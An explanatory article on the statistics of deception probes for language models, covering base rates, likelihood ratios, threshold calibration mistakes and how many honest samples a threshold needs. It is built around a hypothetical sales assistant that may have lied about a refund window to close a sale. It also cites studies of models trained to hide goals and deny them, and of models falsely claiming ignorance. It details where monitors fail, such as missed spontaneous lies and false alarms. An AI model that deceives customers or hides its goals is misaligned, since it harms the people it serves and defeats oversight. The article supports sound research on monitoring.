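# Base rates, false positives and likelihood ratios in probe-based findings of AI deception

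## What a deception probe reports and what an investigator needs to know

A deception probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and scores how much a statement looks like a lie. AI safety researchers develop these probes to audit models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. The probability that a particular statement was a lie depends not only on the probe's score, but also on how often the probe errs and how common lies are among statements of that kind.

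Suppose a software company sells yearly subscriptions through a chat assistant built on a large language model. Before paying, a customer asks about refunds, and the assistant answers that customers can cancel within 30 days for a full refund. The company's terms allow 14 days. The customer cancels on day 20, gets nothing, and complains that the assistant lied to close the sale. The developer says the model made an honest mistake by confusing the current terms with an older version that did allow 30 days. Nobody disputes what the assistant wrote, or that it was false. An outside investigator then runs a deception probe on the activations stored from that conversation, and the refund sentence scores well above the probe's alarm threshold.

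Rereading the sentence will not help much, since the same words could be a lie or a mistake. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Researchers trained the goal into one of them, so its denial is a lie, while the other model's denial is true. With the models' written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, but a probe on the activations still flagged 94% of the lying denials and 3% of the true ones. Activations can therefore contain information that the text lacks, which is the reason to use a probe in the refund case.

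### From activations to a flag

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long, called the token's activation at that layer. Most probes read the residual stream, which *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes as a running sum to which every block of the network writes. A probe typically reads a single layer somewhere in the middle, which takes little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model already has to compute its activations to produce text, so the only added computation is running the probe itself.

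(The stored activations are probably the least realistic part of the refund example. Khatri's software, an open-source library for running probes on live traffic, logs the shape and number format of the activations and leaves out the numbers. An investigator may well have to feed the saved conversation through the same model again and read the activations from the replay, which should match the originals up to small numerical differences if the saved conversation is complete. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, relied on replays too, but it replayed conversations by Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Its probe therefore read the activations of a model that had not written the text.)

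To train a probe, researchers need two sets of activations, one labelled as lies and one as honest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to get them. Researchers take a true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, and present it twice as the model's own answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They drop the last five tokens, so that the text breaks off at "The blue whale is the..." and the probe cannot learn from whether the finished sentence is true. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds a weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum tends to be high under the deceptive instruction and low under the honest one. A probe that uses a weighted sum in this way is called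 a linear probe.

That training set contains no lies. It uses the instruction to deceive as a stand-in for lying, in the hope that the probe will detect something the two have in common. Other researchers train on falsehoods directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. With either method, the probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may be something other than lying. For instance, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates that if the true answer and the answer the task calls for are the same in every training example, it is impossible to tell from the training data which of the two the score measures.

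Once trained, the probe gives a number to each token. A statement has many tokens, so the usual practice is to average. For a statement of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, weights w and a constant b, the score is

s = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b

where w·x is the weighted sum of the numbers in x. Some probes read a single token instead. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, add a follow-up question to the conversation, asking whether the model lied in its last message, and read the activation at the point where it answers yes or no. An investigator could do the same to the refund conversation months later.

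Many probes finish by converting the score to a number between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability. A score of 0.97 could mean a 97% chance of a lie only for statements drawn from a collection like the training data, where half the examples are labeled "lie".

The last step is to choose a threshold. The probe flags every statement whose score exceeds it. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary answers to a public collection of everyday instructions. Small differences in how the threshold is calculated can greatly change the results. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt a well-known 2025 probe by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they found that the released code derived the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe judged each whole answer by its average token score. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of lies flagged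 on one test set from 96% to 73.2%.

### Lies and honest errors

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. In everyday usage, a lie also requires an intention to mislead, and some researchers keep that requirement. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, look for strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They distinguish it from error, hallucination, and knowingly saying something false without intending to deceive. Researchers also disagree about role-play. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, measure belief by what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant, so a model playing a flat-earther counts as lying when it calls the Earth flat.

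Under the belief definition, the refund sentence was a lie if the model internally represented the limit as 14 days but wrote 30. It was an honest error if the model represented 30 as correct, or if it had no settled representation of the limit and produced a plausible number. The definition does not depend on whether the model wrote 30 in order to close the sale, and a probe trained on knowing falsehoods does not measure that.

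Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believed, and each applies to the dispute. First, the conversation may contain the fact. If the assistant's instructions included the current terms, that is evidence of a lie even without a probe. Second, the model may give a different answer once the pressure is gone, so the investigator can ask it the refund question again with no sale at stake. Third, the model's training may have required it to learn the fact. None of this is conclusive (researchers disagree about whether even the standard test examples are real lies), but an investigator rarely has only the probe score to go on.

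### Counting hits and false alarms

If a probe flags 73% of lies and 1% of honest statements, roughly the corrected figures above, it would flag about 74 statements in a set of 100 lies and 100 honest statements, and about 73 of those would be lies.

| | Lies | Honest statements |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 1 |
| Not flagged | 27 | 99 |

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of lies that the probe flags, here 73%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest statements that it flags, here 1%. An honest error, meaning a false statement that the model did not know was false, belongs in the right-hand column. Both rates depend on the threshold. Raising it lowers the FPR and usually lowers the TPR too.

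Balanced accuracy summarizes the table as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of honest statements that the probe does not flag). Here it is (73% + 99%) / 2 = 86%. A probe whose flags are unrelated to lying scores 50%. Because lies and honest statements each count for half, balanced accuracy stays the same however rare lies are, which makes it convenient for comparing probes across test sets.

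AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. Perfect separation gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every lie below every honest statement gets 0. Papers often lead with this figure, which can make a probe look more useful than it is. The best probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the deceptive cases when its threshold allowed 2% false positives, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Cooney and colleagues saw a related gap when they tested probes on models that they had trained to conceal something. The rebuilt 2025 probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on these models, so its scores still carried some information, but its median balanced accuracy was 0.52. At 0.52, the true positive rate is only four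 percentage points higher than the false positive rate, so a flag gives an investigator almost no information.

### Two questions about one flag

The table can answer two questions that people easily confuse. The first is how often the probe flags honest statements. The right-hand column shows that it flags 1 in 100. The second is how probable it is that a particular flagged statement was a lie. The top row shows that 73 of the 74 flagged statements were lies, or about 99%. The share of flagged statements that are lies is called the positive predictive value (PPV).

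The 99% chance that a flagged statement in the table is a lie does not follow from the 1% false positive rate alone. It also depends on the table holding as many lies as honest statements. If the same probe were run on the same 100 lies and 10,000 honest statements, its false positive rate would still be 1%, but it would raise 100 false alarms along with its 73 hits, and only 42% of the flagged statements would be lies.

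The base rate, which is the share of lies among the statements under consideration before anyone reads the probe, has changed. For a single statement, the prior probability is how likely it was to be a lie given everything known except the probe's result. Bayes' rule converts the prior into the posterior probability, which also takes that result into account. The prior for the refund sentence need not equal the base rate across all of the assistant's conversations. Most of what the assistant writes is presumably true, but both sides already know that this sentence was false, so the relevant figure is the share of lies among false statements about refunds. That share could be far higher than the share of lies in all the assistant's traffic, or it could be tiny if the assistant mixes up documents every day and hardly ever lies.

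### Sweeping traffic and judging one statement

Which question matters depends on what the probe is for. An operator can run one over all of a model's traffic to find the few conversations worth a closer look. Google uses probes this way on user-facing versions of Gemini, though to detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks, rather than lies. Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage arrangement in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a full language model reviews the uncertain ones. It used the language model on less than 10% of the inputs and missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. In a set-up like this, a false alarm leads to a second look. The operator mostly needs the two error rates and the volume of traffic, which together determine how many alarms there will be and how much will be missed.

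The investigator of the refund sentence needs a posterior probability that this one statement is deceptive, and may have no better test to run after the probe. How the sentence came to attention also matters. In the example, a customer complained before anyone ran the probe. If a sweep of a million honest statements had flagged the sentence instead, its high score would be the reason anyone was looking at it, and a 1% false positive rate would have flagged about 10,000 honest statements in the same way.

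Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can serve as one auditing tool among several. Moderate accuracy is then enough, and the detector may even respond to something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, because other tools can follow up. They argue that this is enough because the aim is to prevent harm, whatever the model believes, and because a model could have a bad goal without being aware of it, so even perfect honesty would not reveal the goal. The strong hope is that a detector can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, for example that with at least 95% probability it does not believe it has a certain goal. The argument for the strong hope is that the most dangerous models would probably have to be aware of their goals to pursue them consistently without getting caught. A single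 harmful action may also be a mistake that will not recur, so evidence that the model held a harmful goal would be a much better guide to what it will do next.

The weak hope is enough for a sweep but not for the refund dispute, because the customer's accusation is about one belief at one moment, which a detector of general misbehaviour could not settle. In June 2026 Cooney and colleagues judged the strong hope well out of reach. Even on lies that a prompt had asked for, the best probe of its kind on GLM 5.1, one of the more capable models they tested, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91.

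Probes have improved since. Hollinsworth and colleagues reported a median AUROC of 0.94 in October 2026, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' follow-up-question probe on the same seven types of deliberately deceptive model. Hollinsworth and colleagues still name false positives as a possible obstacle to using probes in practice.

The more worrying evidence for the refund case concerns uninstructed lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on one model and 0.98 on a larger one. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely distinguished spontaneous lies from truthful answers. If the assistant lied about the refund, it presumably did so spontaneously. Hollinsworth and colleagues got a more encouraging result on uninstructed falsehoods. They studied the false answers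 that Chinese-developed models give to politically sensitive questions, and their probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. But they scored only the answers that a judge model had rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. A disputed sentence may well resemble the excluded answers.

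## From error rates to the probability that a flagged statement was a lie

Suppose for now that we know the probe in the refund dispute flags 73.2% of lies and 1% of honest statements. The first figure is the corrected true positive rate that Cooney and colleagues found for the 2025 probe on a set of role-playing lies.

### Counting cases

If the probe scores 100,000 statements, of which 100 are lies, it flags about 73 of the lies and 999 (1%) of the 99,900 honest statements. Of the 1,072 flagged statements, only 73 are lies, so the positive predictive value is 73/1,072, or 6.8%.

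The total of 100,000 makes no difference to the answer. With N statements and a base rate of p, the probe flags N × p × TPR lies and N × (1 − p) × FPR honest statements. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two cancels N and leaves

PPV = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

This is Bayes' rule applied to a flag. The numerator is the share of all statements that are flagged lies, and the denominator is the share of all statements that are flagged, whether lies or honest.

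People do much better with the counts than with the formula. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 24% of participants solved such problems when the numbers came as counts, against 4% when they came as probabilities. (Their own experiment suggests one reason why the 24% isn't higher: many participants turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating.)

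### The same rule in odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the example there are 100 lies to 99,900 honest statements, so the odds that a randomly chosen statement is a lie are 1 to 999. Among the flagged statements the odds are 73.2 to 999. The flag has multiplied the odds by 73.2, and it would have done so from any starting mix, because 73.2% of the lies and 1% of the honest statements end up in the flagged pile. In symbols:

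(p × TPR) / ((1 − p) × FPR) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of a finding if the statement was a lie, divided by its probability under a stated alternative. Here the finding is a flag and the alternative is that the statement was honest, so the LR is TPR divided by FPR, or about 73.2. Multiplying the prior odds of a lie, 1 to 999, by the LR gives odds of 0.0733. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, and 0.0733/1.0733 is the same 6.8% as before.

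The odds form keeps apart two things that the first formula mixes. The LR depends on the probe and its threshold, while the prior odds depend on everything else known about the case. The customer and the developer may disagree wildly about how often the assistant lies and still agree that a flag multiplies the odds by 73. (A flag records only that the score exceeded the threshold. A score far above it may be stronger evidence than one just above it, so an exact score has an LR of its own.)

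### One probe at four base rates

| Base rate of lies | Flagged lies per 100,000 statements | Flagged honest statements per 100,000 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36,600 | 500 | 98.7% |
| 2% | 1,464 | 980 | 59.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73 | 999 | 6.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |

Every row uses the same probe and threshold. Once lies are rare, almost every statement is honest, so the number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, while the number of correct flags falls in proportion to the base rate.

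Doctors face the same problem with individual patients. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) uses the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that detects 72% of cancers and gives a false positive in 7% of healthy men. If 80% of 80-year-olds with certain symptoms have the disease, one who tests positive has a 97% chance of having it. For a 25-year-old with an assumed prior of 0.5%, the chance after a positive test is less than 5%.

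In the refund dispute, a flag raises the probability of a lie to 89% if one in ten of the assistant's false statements about refunds is a lie. If only one in a thousand is a lie, the flagged statement was still most likely a mistake. How often models lie has to be estimated separately.

The table also assumes that TPR and FPR stay fixed while the base rate changes. In medicine this is only roughly true. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies, in which tests tended to have a higher FPR where the disease was more common, while their TPR barely changed. Real traffic will probably differ from a benchmark in more than its share of lies, so the 1% FPR may not carry over.

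### Working backwards

Bayes' rule can also be solved for the base rate or error rate needed to reach a given level of confidence. A flag is as likely to be right as wrong when the posterior odds are 1. This requires prior odds of 1/73.2, or a base rate of about 1.35% (1 lie in 74 statements). Below that rate, most flags are false alarms. For flags to be right 95% of the time, Cooney and colleagues' example of a high-confidence claim, the posterior odds must be 19. The prior odds must then be 19/73.2, which is a base rate of about 21%.

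If only 1 statement in 1,000 were a lie, raising the odds of a lie from 1:999 to 19:1 would require an LR of 19 × 999, or 18,981. With the TPR still at 73.2%, the FPR would have to be 0.732/18,981, or about 1 in 26,000, compared with the probe's actual FPR of 1 in 100.

Catching more lies would hardly raise the PPV. A probe that caught every lie at the same 1% FPR would have an LR of 100, and its PPV at 1 lie in 1,000 would rise from 6.8% to 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms. If a stricter threshold caught only 20% of lies, a PPV of 95% would require an FPR of about 1 in 95,000.

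Some current detectors perform much worse than even the example probe. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared six detectors on lies that four open-weight models had produced themselves. At thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each test set, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. The LR was therefore at most 47, which gives a PPV of at most about 4.5% when 1 statement in 1,000 is a lie.

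As a rule of thumb, when lies are rare, cutting the FPR about tenfold offsets a tenfold drop in the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical fraud defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. If only 0.1% are attacks, 8.3% are justified, but cutting wrongful interruptions to 0.1% of harmless interactions raises that to 47.4%.

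The same paper recommends calculating the PPV across a plausible range of base rates, because operators rarely know the true rate precisely. It also suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks may be more common. The software company could similarly run its probe only on statements about prices and contract terms. That would raise the PPV only if the assistant lies more often about those than about other things.

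### What the absence of a flag shows

Suppose the refund sentence had scored below the threshold, and the developer offered this as evidence of an honest mistake. The probe fails to flag 26.8% of lies and 99% of honest statements, so the LR of no flag is 0.268/0.99, or about 0.27. The absence of a flag therefore divides the odds of a lie by about 3.7, a much smaller change than the roughly 73-fold increase from a flag.

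The absence of a flag is weak support for honesty. It lowers the probability of a lie from 50% to only 21%, and to get to 5% or less, the prior must already be about 16% or lower. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a study of tests for a grapevine disease, repeats a common scale on which an LR between 0.2 and 0.5 produces a small but sometimes important change in probability, and an LR above 10 produces a large and often conclusive one. The scale describes the absence of a flag about right, but it is less helpful for a flag. The flag's LR of 73 counts as "often conclusive", yet the probability of a lie is only 6.8% after a flag when 1 statement in 1,000 is a lie.

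When lies are rare, the absence of a flag can look more impressive than it is. At 1 lie in 1,000, 99.9% of all statements are honest before the probe is used. An unflagged statement has only about a 1 in 3,700 chance of being a lie, so a developer could truthfully report that 99.97% of unflagged statements were honest.

The 0.27 also holds only for lies that the probe catches 73.2% of the time. The hardest lies to detect in Al Zami and colleagues' tests were a model's claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question when it had been shown to know it. One probe generally scored these lies higher than honest answers, but it flagged none of the lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of everyday answers. If a probe never flags a certain kind of lie, the absence of a flag is no evidence against that kind of lie.

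### Why AUROC and balanced accuracy cannot answer the question

AUROC and balanced accuracy don't change with the base rate, so neither is enough on its own to calculate a PPV. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, show this for AUROC with a constructed example. Two groups each contain 100 positive cases, with the same scores in both groups. The negative cases also follow the same pattern of scores in both, but the first group has 100 of them and the second has 1,900. The AUROC is 0.934 in both groups. At the same threshold, the classifier correctly flags 68 positives in each group, but it also flags 4 negatives in the first and 76 in the second. Its PPV is therefore 94.4% in the first group and 47.2% in the second.

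A second problem is that AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that it equals one minus the average false positive rate (FPR) across thresholds set at each lie's score. Lenient thresholds that nobody would use therefore count as much as strict ones. When lies are rare, only thresholds with a tiny FPR matter, and these barely affect AUROC. Two probes that differ only where the FPR is below 0.1% have AUROCs at most 0.001 apart, even if one catches half the lies in that range and the other catches none.

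Balanced accuracy does refer to a threshold, but it hides how the errors divide. The example probe has a balanced accuracy of 86.1%. So does a probe that flags 99% of lies and 26.8% of honest statements:

| | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | LR of a flag | LR of no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example probe | 73.2% | 1% | 86.1% | 73 | 0.27 |
| Probe with the errors reversed | 99% | 26.8% | 86.1% | 3.7 | 0.014 |

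A flag from the first probe would help the customer's case far more than a flag from the second. A clean result would help the developer much more if it came from the second probe. An investigator who knew only the 86.1% figure could not tell which probe had produced the finding.

A true positive rate can also mislead on its own. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) lists a probe that caught 76% of the lies in one test set, where models under pressure picked answers they had previously rejected. Its AUROC there was 0.31, which is worse than chance. For the AUROC to be that low, the probe must also have flagged more than half of the honest answers at the same threshold, so its LR was at most about 1.3.

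*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when events are rare, because AUROC measures how well a model separates two groups and was never meant to give a PPV. Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (precision is another name for PPV), which responds to the base rate. In Baygin and colleagues' example, it falls from 0.918 to 0.463. But it responds to the base rate of the test set, so a test set with too many lies would still make a probe look better than it is. McDermott and colleagues also reject the widespread belief that the area under the precision-recall curve is generally the better measure for rare events.

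Test sets for lie detectors tend to contain many lies. In their main test of prompted lying, for example, Cooney and colleagues generated two answers to each trivia question, one after an instruction to be honest and one after an instruction to lie. This design is sensible for comparing detectors because it gives plenty of both kinds of answer. It also sets the prior odds to 1, so the posterior odds equal the LR and the example probe's flags are right 98.7% of the time. Someone who saw the probe's results on such a test could easily conclude that a flag is enough to establish that an answer was a lie.

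Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, asked language models to judge whether a text contained a hidden attempt to manipulate the reader, and checked how the results changed with the share of manipulative texts. On one type of manipulation, with half of the texts manipulative, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the cases and 82% of its flags were right, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4.6 (0.82/0.18). If only 5% of the texts were manipulative, about 19% of its flags would be right. GPT-4.1 had also been told which type of manipulation to look for, an advantage that an auditor would often lack.

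### A measured parallel: tools that check citations

Citation checkers are also used to detect something rare, but a fake reference is easier to verify than a lie, and the checkers' error rates come from a large test. Language models sometimes invent references, and conferences have started to screen submissions for them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested such tools on a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries, some real and some fabricated or altered. Without access to any database, GPT-5.1 flagged 83.7% of the bad entries and 41.1% of the real ones, an LR of about 2. On the main test set, where 54% of the entries were bad, about 71% of its flags were right.

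Kim and colleagues then applied Bayes' rule with a base rate of 2%, which they consider realistic for a conference. At that rate, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right, and the rest would be on genuine references. The 2% is a rough estimate because published audits mostly count affected papers rather than individual references.

| Tool | TPR | FPR | PPV at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
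| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| Lookup of the reference's digital identifier | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 caught the most bad entries of these five, but its flags were the least likely to be correct. The simple lookup had the lowest FPR but ranked third by PPV because it missed most of the bad entries. The ranking depends on the LR, the ratio of the share of bad entries caught to the FPR, so it stays the same at every base rate even though the PPVs change. Claude Opus 4.7's PPV would be 2.9% if 1 reference in 200 were bad and 71.6% if 30% were.

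To flag a reference is to accuse a named author, much as flagging the refund sentence accuses the company's assistant. Kim and colleagues recommend treating a flag as a reason for a person to check the reference, not as a finding. That check may take only a few minutes in a library catalogue.

The error rates that go into Bayes' rule were also unstable. Rewording the instructions changed a model's FPR by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1's FPR rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers published after most of the models' training data ended. New submissions cite many recent papers, so a conference that relied on the benchmark's FPR would have expected far too few false alarms.

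## How a probe's false positive rate is measured

In the refund example, Cooney and colleagues set the false positive rate at 1% before testing the probe on any lies. The probe may flag more or less than 1% of the sales assistant's honest statements about refunds.

### Setting the threshold on ordinary chat

The usual procedure starts with conversations that presumably contain no lies. Cooney and colleagues used Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with completions. They ran the probe over the completions, averaged the token scores within each response, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile, the score that 1% of the responses exceed. The threshold stays fixed while the probe scores the test set. For the probe run on the answer to a follow-up question, they added the same question to the Alpaca conversations so that the calibration and test scores came from the same kind of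 token.

Measuring the false positive rate on everyday instructions requires no labeling, because such instructions give a model little reason to lie. If a few lies did slip in, their high scores would make the threshold too strict rather than too lenient. The procedure also lets researchers compare detectors at the same false positive rate. For an operator who scans mostly everyday chat, the measured rate is roughly the one to expect in practice.

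The probe's 1% false positive rate on the Alpaca responses is not a finding, because its threshold was chosen to produce that rate. The probe should also flag about 1% of new responses of the same kind, but its rate on other honest material is unknown and can be very different. The refund investigator needs to know how often the probe flags false statements that the model believed, and a collection of everyday chat does not separate those from other responses.

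A threshold set on chat can also waste information in the scores. The rebuilt 2025 probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.52 on the models trained to conceal something, where its median AUROC was still 0.75. A probe with that AUROC always has some threshold that gives a balanced accuracy of at least 0.65. (If the TPR never exceeds the FPR by more than j, the AUROC is at most 1/2 + j − j²/2, so an AUROC of 0.75 requires a j of at least 0.29.) A strict threshold normally gives up some balanced accuracy in exchange for fewer false alarms, but 0.52 is barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

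When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on AI agents with a hidden side task, they set the threshold at the 99th percentile of probe scores on the honest steps in the test itself. This fixes the FPR at 1% on those steps, so the TPR is what an operator could achieve with a perfectly placed threshold. A real operator would need steps already known to be honest to set the threshold this way. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* instead reports a measured FPR, the share of truthful responses that the detector flags in a held-out part of the task data.

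### A threshold computed from the wrong scores

Even on Alpaca, the accuracy of the 1% figure depends on the code that computes it. Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which had a reported TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. They followed the published description, which calls for one average score per response and a threshold that 1% of responses exceed, but could not match the reported performance.

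They got it only by copying the token-based threshold in the released code. The code pooled the token scores from all the calibration responses and set the threshold at their 99th percentile, although the probe judged whole responses. Correcting the threshold lowered the TPR on the role-playing test to 73.2%, the figure used in the refund example.

They remark that one might not expect the difference to matter much. The direction is odd too. Single tokens vary more than averages do, so the 99th percentile of the tokens should normally be the higher of the two cut-offs, and correcting it should have raised the TPR. Response length could explain the opposite result. Imagine 980 calibration responses of 100 tokens each and 20 responses of only two tokens, with the short ones scoring highest. The short responses supply 40 of 98,040 tokens, far less than 1%, so the pooled threshold falls below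 their scores. The probe then flags all 20 of them, which is already 2% of the responses. (This is only a possible explanation. Cooney and colleagues do not give one.)

The TPR fell because the corrected threshold is higher, which means that the old one flagged more than 1% of the Alpaca responses. The 96% TPR was therefore not measured at a 1% FPR, so dividing one by the other to get an LR of 96 was never valid. If the old threshold had flagged 5% of the responses, for example, the LR would have been about 19, well below the corrected probe's 73.

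Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that threshold selection was very unstable, and that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could change the true positive rate a lot. Cooney and colleagues list fragile thresholds, mislabelled lies and unverified beliefs among the recurring problems that can substantially change headline results in this field. A simple check for this mistake is to run the finished probe, with its final threshold, on a new batch of honest responses and count how many it flags.

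### What counts as one alarm

The pooled-token mistake confused tokens with responses, and one can also confuse responses with whole conversations. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that a false positive rate should be measured per unit that someone has to review after an alarm, which may be a conversation or an entire task. A probe may check such a unit many times, and a single flag raises the alarm.

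Suppose each check of an honest unit has a false positive rate of p. If the checks are independent, the chance that all n of them stay below the threshold is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

FPR of the unit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 5% per check, ten checks give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%.

| Checks per unit | Unit FPR at 5% per check, if independent | Possible range | Unit FPR at 1% per check, if independent | Possible range |
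|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 5–25% | 4.9% | 1–5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 5–50% | 9.6% | 1–10% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 5–100% | 18.2% | 1–20% |

Checks within one conversation are rarely independent, since the sentences share a topic and a style. If a conversation has n checks, each with a false positive rate (FPR) of p, then without any assumption about dependence, the conversation's FPR can lie anywhere from p to np (or 100%, if np is larger). It equals p if the checks always raise false alarms together, and np if no conversation ever gets more than one. The FPR of a single check therefore does not determine the FPR of a conversation, even if more single sentences are tested. Measuring the conversation's FPR requires counting how many conversations get at least one false alarm.

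In the refund dispute, the 1% false positive rate applies if the investigator scored only the refund sentence, which the customer had already picked out. If the assistant wrote 20 sentences and the investigator scored them all and reported the highest score, an honest conversation would have had up to a 20% chance of producing a false positive. To keep the rate for the whole conversation at 1%, the rate per sentence would have to be about 0.05%, if the sentences' scores were independent.

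*AgentDecept* measures detection per complete run of a task but false positives per neutral turn. Its probe caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 2% per turn. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so the false positive rate for a complete honest run could be anywhere from about 2% to 32%. Dividing 56.8% by 2% therefore does not give a valid likelihood ratio.

The probe's AUROC of 0.979 limits how high the FPR can be, if it compares complete runs, as the counts of 37 deceptive and 295 other runs suggest. By McDermott and colleagues' result, the FPR averaged over thresholds set at each deceptive run's score is then 2.1%. The probe missed the 43.2% of deceptive runs that scored below its threshold, and the FPR at those lower scores is at least as high as at the threshold. The FPR at the threshold therefore cannot exceed 2.1%/0.432, or about 5%, which makes the LR of a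 flagged run at least 11 or so. If false alarms had occurred independently across turns, the FPR would have been 28% and the LR only 2, so the false alarms must have been heavily concentrated in a few runs.

Setting the threshold on complete units avoids the problem. For example, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold of a cyber misuse probe so that it flags at most 5% of complete harmless traces.

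### How many honest examples a threshold needs

Suppose the investigator has m independent honest units of the right kind and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. None of the m is flagged, but the true FPR may still be above zero, so the investigator needs to work out how large it could be.

Call the target rate α, and let q be the score that exactly a share α of all honest units exceed. The threshold is too lenient only if it falls below q, and this happens only if all m scores fall below q. Each has a probability of 1 − α of doing so, which makes the probability of a bad threshold (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05:

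(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

| False positive rate to certify | Independent honest units needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A probe must classify about 3/r honest statements without a false positive to show, with 95% confidence, that its false positive rate is below r. At a base rate of 1 lie in 1,000, a false positive rate of 1 in 26,000 would make flags 95% reliable, but certifying that rate would take about 78,000 honest statements. The sample size therefore also limits how large a likelihood ratio anyone can defend.

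These are minimum sample sizes, and a threshold based on the minimum is stricter than it needs to be, so the probe misses more lies. With 59 units, the true FPR at the highest score averages 1/60, or 1.7%, although the guarantee is only for 5%. A larger sample allows a more lenient threshold with the same guarantee. For a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, Gao had 372 suitable requests that the model did not refuse. That was enough to put the 5% threshold at the twelfth-highest score, which 11 of the requests (3.0%) exceeded.

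The ordinary 99th-percentile rule leaves no margin for sampling error. It sets the threshold at a score that 1% of the sampled honest responses exceed, so the true FPR is about as likely to be above 1% as below it. With a small sample, the true FPR could be well above 1%. For example, if one of 100 honest responses exceeds the threshold, the 95% upper limit on the FPR is 4.7%.

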